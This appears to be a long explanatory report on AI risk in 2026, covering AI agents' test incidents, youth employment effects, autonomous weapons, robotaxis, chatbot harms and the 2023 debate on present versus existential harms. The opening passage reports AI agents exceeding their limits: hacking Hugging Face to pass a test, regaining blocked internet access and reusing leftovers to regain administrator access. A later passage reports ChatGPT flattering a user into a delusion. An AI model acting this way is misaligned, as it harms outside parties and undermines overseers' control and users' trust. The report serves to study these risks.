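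Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. That charge is hard to apply to Coxon, who had just quit. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but they say the warnings are impossible to validate. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Outsiders can learn from it how worried a well-placed researcher is, but they can't see how he arrived at the number.

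People who stress the test conditions find the incidents much less alarming. The developers had switched off safeguards, some tasks had no legitimate solution, and several agents had false information about their surroundings. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they mustn't do on the internet. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

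There is good evidence that the conditions mattered. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software its customers get. After studying the incident, it also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert had also reached OpenAI's staff, and it didn't stop anything.

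Faulty tasks only partly explain the incidents. AISI found that some agents acted outside their limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Developers will also continue to test their most capable models without the usual safeguards, because they need to know what those models can do. Unless they change how they run these tests, the riskiest conditions will keep occurring inside the companies with the strongest models.

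Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is harder to believe given that AISI does not sell models and that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

### What the incidents mean for the four steps

The incidents most strongly support the claim that training can produce a wrong goal. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill, but hundreds of them spent days attacking another company to get a passing score. Hägele and colleagues had expected the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The July agents did get in one another's way, but they pursued their goal steadily enough to break into a professionally defended system.

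The incidents show that the agents could hack, but they show little about their other capabilities. The agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about, and they regained internet access after OpenAI had shut them out. But AISI's most determined agent failed to persuade one cautious maintainer to accept its code. OpenAI stopped using the research model by 25 July and reported no attempt by the agents to prevent this, so the incidents don't show what such agents would do if they wanted to stay switched on.

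The agents had no access to anything that many lives depend on. They did gain access well beyond what OpenAI had given them, as the argument from power-seeking predicts, but only to more computers and accounts.

The attack happened too fast for OpenAI to correct it in time, though people could repair most of the damage afterwards by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. Ending the agents' runs was not enough, because on 19 July agents in a separate test found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI.

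The incidents don't show whether a wrong goal would lead an AI agent to make a lasting bid for control. The motives investigators found in July concerned the test and the group of agents taking it, and such motives give an agent little reason to want power once the test is over.

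## How many jobs is AI costing?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The best-supported finding at the end of 2026 is that companies in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, because rising interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

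### How economists look for AI's effect

Companies rarely record when AI is the reason they didn't hire someone, so economists can't count the missing jobs directly. Instead, they give each occupation an exposure score, which is high for accountants and low for nurses. One method splits the occupation into tasks and rates how easily a language model could do each one. Another counts how often people use a chatbot for those tasks.

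The next step is to compare employment in exposed and unexposed jobs since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Suppose it has grown by 2 per cent in exposed jobs and 8 per cent in the rest. A recession that hit both equally could not explain the six-point gap. AI might, but so might anything else that hit exposed jobs harder. Economists therefore also compare jobs that are equally sensitive to interest rates, for example, or workers of different ages in the same occupation. Each comparison can weaken a rival explanation, but together they can't rule out all of them.

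### The gap among young Americans

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in all, and the paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers for every 100 in November 2022, rather than 110). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

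Total employment among young people fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. The 19 per cent figure is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to see whether people handed tasks over to the model or worked on them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over, with no such pattern where they work with the model. One possible reason is that new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, which AI can replace more easily than what people learn on the job.

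### Could something else explain the gap?

Critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Economists at Google pointed to interest rates, which began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at about 18 percentage points. The sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data, however, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

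The end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, but the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, so the decline isn't only due to technology companies having hired too many programmers.

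Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for weak junior hiring. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and companies may avoid hiring beginners whom they can't easily train at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker when they accounted for remote work.

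In the payroll records, a similar adjustment reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to their own data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and identified junior workers by role, not age.

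Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The education adjustment correctly removes a rival cause if graduates' jobs are doing badly because disrupted schooling during the pandemic left young graduates less prepared. But if AI is replacing textbook knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Occupations with few graduates also show a gap, so poor schooling among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

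ADP's sample also has too many large firms and too many exposed jobs to be typical of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In a large national survey it was only 2.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 19 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the national gap, although the survey comparison ends before the most recent AI systems arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

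### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) avoids the problem of an untypical sample by using French labour ministry records of every permanent hire and every end of a permanent contract from January 2019 to March 2026. *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) lists accountants and secretaries among the most exposed workers, and childminders and nurses among the least.

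Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference was smaller for older workers. But contracts also ended less often, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

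The French figure of 28 per cent is for hires, while the American figure of 19 per cent is for people employed, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose a company has 100 young employees, of whom 20 leave each year, and normally hires 20 replacements. If it hires 28 per cent fewer, it takes on about 14 and ends the year with six fewer young employees. But if six of the leavers stay because the job market is weak, the total remains at 100, even though the company still hires six fewer newcomers.

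It is also unclear how many French companies use AI. Actu Alt Plus puts the share at 18 per cent among companies with at least ten employees. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the central bank in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. A fall of 28 per cent is easier to attribute to AI if the higher figure is closer to the truth, though companies may also hold back on hiring because they expect to use AI later.

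Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence in November 2026 that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is good evidence that something else was hurting young Canadians, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect from AI, since hiring in France also fell in the least exposed jobs, though by much less than in more exposed ones.

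Sweden may be an intermediate case. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes research that attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But the research also finds that young people are having more trouble getting AI-related jobs, while employment among older workers is rising.

### The missing office jobs

RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are ones that the trend predicted but employers never added.

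Not all of the 1.5 million can be attributed to AI, because the figure assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) listed three reasons for the decline in office jobs. Companies were correcting their overhiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations and automating work, partly with AI. Streamlining could explain a fall far below the trend, with or without AI, but a correction doesn't easily explain one, because it should bring employment back to the trend.

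This estimate seems to conflict with the payroll study, which found no widespread displacement. One reason is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed jobs with other jobs, not with an earlier trend. Another is that their sample includes only firms that lasted throughout the period, so it leaves out any that closed. Employment at the sampled firms grew faster than in the country as a whole.

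### Never hired or laid off

The American and French studies attribute the decline mainly to reduced hiring. In the ADP records, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. But DG Trésor, the French treasury, has reported the first redundancies attributable to AI, mainly in finance and information technology, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

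Losing a long-held job does lasting damage. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms had long-term losses averaging 25 per cent of their earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving men in the state were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later.

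The closest evidence on people who never get hired comes from those who finish their education in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who did so earned about 9 per cent less at first. The loss halved within five years and faded within ten, partly because they moved to better employers. Starting work in a recession may also harm health later in life. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socioeconomic Decline and Death*, found higher death rates from the late thirties onwards among Americans who started work during the recession of the early 1980s.

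On this evidence, a layoff is usually worse for the person than a slow start to a career. But earlier graduates caught up after recessions ended, and today's may not if AI permanently removes the jobs in which beginners learn a profession. Graduates who are never hired are also easier to overlook than laid-off workers, because they don't appear in layoff figures and often can't claim unemployment benefit.

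### Labour's share of income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half.

AI can't be responsible for most of the long decline. Labour's share of income had been falling since about 2000, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but not necessarily by replacing workers. If a country's income is 100 and workers receive 50, their share falls to 49.5 per cent when profits rise by 1 and pay stays the same. Higher profits at chip companies could have this effect even if every worker kept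 the same job and wage.

If AI were already making exposed workers' labour much less valuable, their pay should be falling behind other workers' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and wages often take years to adjust. Still, the fall in labour's share of income is much weaker evidence of displacement than the hiring figures.

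### How fast could the losses grow?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The best argument for such a forecast is that AI is improving at most office tasks at once. A bookkeeper replaced by AI can't become a claims clerk instead if AI can do that job too. Computing power may not be a limit, since Li and Bye's projections of chip production allow for more AI agents than the United States has knowledge workers.

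The gap for young workers in the ADP sample widened by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would take about seven more years to reach 50 per cent, and AI did not cause all of the gap. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the losses would have to accelerate a great deal. That could happen if agents become reliable enough to do whole jobs rather than parts of them.

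The case for gradual adjustment rests on what companies have done after adopting AI. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment and sales rose at French firms that adopted AI, apparently because higher productivity let them grow. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable, though it fell where firms used AI for administrative processes. A growing firm may take business from rivals that then cut staff, so these gains may not hold for the whole economy. The results also predate the AI agents of 2026.

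The firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed in 2026 expected AI to have only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Managers may underestimate what AI will soon be able to do, but their expectations matter because they decide whom to hire. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that organisations take years to change how they work, which is another reason to expect employment to change slowly.

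So far, companies have cut jobs mostly by not filling them, which limits how fast employment can fall. If a fifth of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it takes about three years to lose half its workforce, while layoffs could do the same in a week. A sustained rise in layoffs among experienced workers in exposed jobs would therefore be a much stronger sign of mass displacement than a further fall in hiring.

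## What harm do weapons, vehicles, chatbots and other AI systems do now?

AI systems also contribute to deaths, injuries and humiliation, but the evidence is very uneven. Researchers can compare the safety of driverless cars and human drivers per mile, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who died in war because software picked the wrong target.

### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that the weapon attacks when its sensors detect a match for a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

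Such a weapon does not need to contain AI. A landmine fits the definition because a footstep sets it off, and mines have harmed civilians for much longer than robots have. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey, found that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 5,757 people in 2023, most of them civilians.

The definition leaves out a drone that locks on to a target its pilot has already chosen, because a person selected the target. It also leaves out *decision-support systems*, which recommend targets to officers who then decide whether to attack. The ICRC lists these as a separate concern.

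Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons and can step in. But supervision can fail, as it did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2005 that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. The deaths came from an error in which the system, meant to destroy enemy missiles, mistook friendly aircraft for them.

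### Ukraine and Gaza

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers have built drones that steer themselves for the last part of the flight, after the pilot marks a target. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons as the International Committee of the Red Cross defines them, because a person still chooses the target.

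A few weapons may already find and attack targets on their own. In 2023 the maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, claimed in *New Scientist* that it could do this with 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that Ukrainian forces had used it that way on a small scale. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but no army has adopted such drones widely.

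Human pilots flew the drones that have harmed the most civilians in Ukraine. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Their pilots usually see the target on live video. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately hunted civilians with drones in Kherson province. Human control does not protect civilians when the pilot wants to kill them. Where such a drone uses AI, the harm comes from misuse.

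The main evidence about Gaza concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine *+972* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time in a check of several hundred names, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

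If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the officers also said that in the early weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. In ten such strikes, the software would have picked about one wrong person, while the policy would have allowed at least 150 civilian deaths. On this account, most of the danger to civilians came from rules people wrote.

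The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target themselves. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of November 2025, but no public record shows how many resulted from a software recommendation. If the officers' account is right, the misidentifications were plain errors that commanders knew about and accepted.

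### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The convention's latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous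 weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes binding.

Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws do apply, as the ICRC agrees. An army may not attack civilians or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, whatever weapon it uses. Supporters of a treaty answer that the drafters did not have automated targeting in mind. A commander has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, which is difficult if the weapon will choose the target and the moment later. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations at once. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

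Even if the experts finish on time, 14 years will have passed between the first talks and a finished text. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press. Some observers want supporters to negotiate elsewhere, as countries did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. That treaty has saved many lives, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and they could stay out of this one too.

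Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These promises differ, because a rule that covers only major actions would keep AI from starting a war by itself but would allow a single drone to choose whom to kill.

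China's side was less specific. Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the military agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two countries did agree in writing in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel could help if one side mistook an AI system's action for an attack.

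### Driverless vehicles

The robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, are safer than the average human driver on ordinary trips in the cities where they have driven most. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving without anyone at the wheel with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so this estimate is uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. The cars also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

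Waymo employees wrote that study, but insurance claims support its findings. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that the cars had led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have led to about 26 over the same distance.

These studies can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause less than one death in 56.7 million miles. The studies also provide little evidence about snow, other companies' cars, or motorways, where Waymo had carried few passengers by then.

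Driverless cars tend to fail in ways that an attentive person would not. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the federal regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

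Waymo has had milder failures that affected many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm. So many requests arrived together that the replies came late and cars blocked junctions. Human approval was a sensible requirement for a single car but worked badly when hundreds needed it at once. That month Waymo also recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further cases after an earlier update meant to fix the problem.

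Unlike driverless cars, driver-assistance systems require a person to keep watching the road. The US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024 after finding 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Many drivers had relied on it too much. "Misuse" here means inattention, not intent to harm.

Almost all these failures are plain errors. The Cruise car's goal of getting out of the traffic was reasonable, but it got the pedestrian's location wrong. Better perception would have prevented the injury.

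### Chatbots, suicide and delusion

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to the news site Tech Policy Press. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

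The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, brought one of the best-known private suits. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework, discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court reply that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms.

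Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm in other messages. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission shows that the product had a defect, but not that the defect caused a particular death.

Lawsuits over other chatbots have also left the question of cause unresolved. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several families' claims, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died in Florida. A settlement avoids a trial, so no court decides what happened.

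Counting deaths among ChatGPT users would not show whether the chatbot makes suicide more or less likely. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so about 70,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may well be better off for having something to talk to in the middle of the night. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such people safer or less safe, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use it.

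In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He gave the full transcript to *The New York Times*, so his delusion is unusually well documented. He had asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt it when he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false. But when the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue part of the original conversation, both encouraged the delusion too. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to have helped him more than switching models.

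Brooks's case is small-scale misalignment. He wanted the truth, and OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to tell it, but the chatbot flattered him instead, as GPT-4o had flattered its users that April. The suicide cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's defence in effect blames Adam Raine's death on misuse. But the company had trained ChatGPT to steer people in danger towards help, so if the model stopped doing so in a long conversation, it failed to pursue the goal its makers intended. If a reply only missed the signs of danger, that would be an error.

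OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update had reduced the share of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health by 65 to 80 per cent. The company also introduced parental controls.

### Wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes and biased decisions

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs. In 2020, a false match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in front of his family for a watch theft he had nothing to do with. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested in this way. The software made plain errors, which are unavoidable when it searches millions of faces for a resemblance. The police then treated a possible match as an identification, often without checking an alibi or other basic evidence.

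Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. This was misuse, and the company had made it easy by putting the tool one click away from other people's pictures.

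Biased decisions can come from a badly chosen proxy. Many American hospitals used software to find patients who needed extra care, and it ranked them by the likely cost of their treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The software predicted costs well, but the hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, so this was a simple form of misalignment rather than a plain error. Robodebt used averaged income as a similarly poor proxy.

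### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects public reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Most of the reports are news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

The database relies on news reports, so it grows when more people use AI and when more journalists write about it. Both happened, so the 56 per cent rise in incidents does not show that AI became 56 per cent more harmful. The number of incidents also does not measure the amount of harm, because one mistaken arrest and three million fake images from one chatbot can each count as a single incident.

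Crash statistics for automated cars are more useful than databases of chatbot incidents because US regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven. Researchers can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. No database of chatbot incidents has a comparable measure of total use, and no company has to report every harmful conversation.

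Databases also miss incidents that stay private, as Google's test incidents did at first, and armies seldom publish their targeting errors. Editors are less likely to see reports in languages other than English. The easiest harms to miss are those whose victims don't know that software was involved. For example, a patient whom a hospital's software ranked too low had no way to tell, and researchers found the pattern only after obtaining the records of thousands of patients.

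## Why do some people put present-day harms first?

Of the people who would put present-day harms first, some consider an AI catastrophe a fantasy, while others accept the danger but think it gets too much attention. Most of their arguments date from a public quarrel in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The dispute of 2023

The quarrel began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000 of them, asked all AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They warned that companies were racing to build digital minds that nobody could reliably control, and asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over every job.

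The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" for its description of language models as systems that string words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They dismissed the "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four listed authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

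The complaint was partly unfair, because the letter also called for legal liability when AI causes harm and for watermarks to identify fake media. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the watermarking proposal. But the letter did not mention anyone AI had already hurt.

A second statement, published on 30 May, was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

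The scientific journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

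### Harm that has already happened

The simplest reason to put present-day harms first is that they are real. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, says the first concern should be suffering that existing or imminent technology is known to cause, such as governments using face recognition to track people. It compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe out humanity, but which governments spend little to prevent because it is unlikely.

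The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who have both held senior posts at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, think this gets risk management backwards. Their reply to *Nature*, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), gives the example of a hospital that tests many healthy people with mild chest pain. Most of the tests are unnecessary, but sending home someone with a life-threatening heart problem would be far worse. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

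The asteroid comparison supports Price and Connelly more than it supports Richards and colleagues. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth and calculated that none of them will hit it soon, so modest spending on that risk is reasonable. Nobody has a comparable survey of the dangers from AI.

Present-day harms also vary in how certain they are. We know that police arrested Robert Williams because of a false facial recognition match, but nobody knows how many young people AI has kept out of work or whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. The argument from certainty therefore favours well-documented harms, such as wrongful arrests, over some that may be much larger. The events of 2026 did not weaken this argument, because an attack by AI agents on a software company doesn't change the evidence that wrongful arrests happen.

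### Who suffers the harm

Gebru and colleagues care about who gets hurt as well as how many. Their examples include immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies took. These people had little say in how companies built the systems and gain little from them. On this view, justice requires those who caused the harm to repair it, even if something worse might happen later.

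*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that AI safety researchers have decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. The study used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking papers on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

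The sorting method explains some of this result. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. The safety category was also broad enough to include work on how models function and how to secure them, so its growth doesn't show that researchers have turned to studying extinction risk. But the sorting method doesn't explain all of the separation, because 55 per cent of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

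Silva's stronger evidence comes from leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra safeguards. Most call for these safeguards when a model poses risks involving biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, but not when it puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing or employment. The chip company NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere are exceptions.

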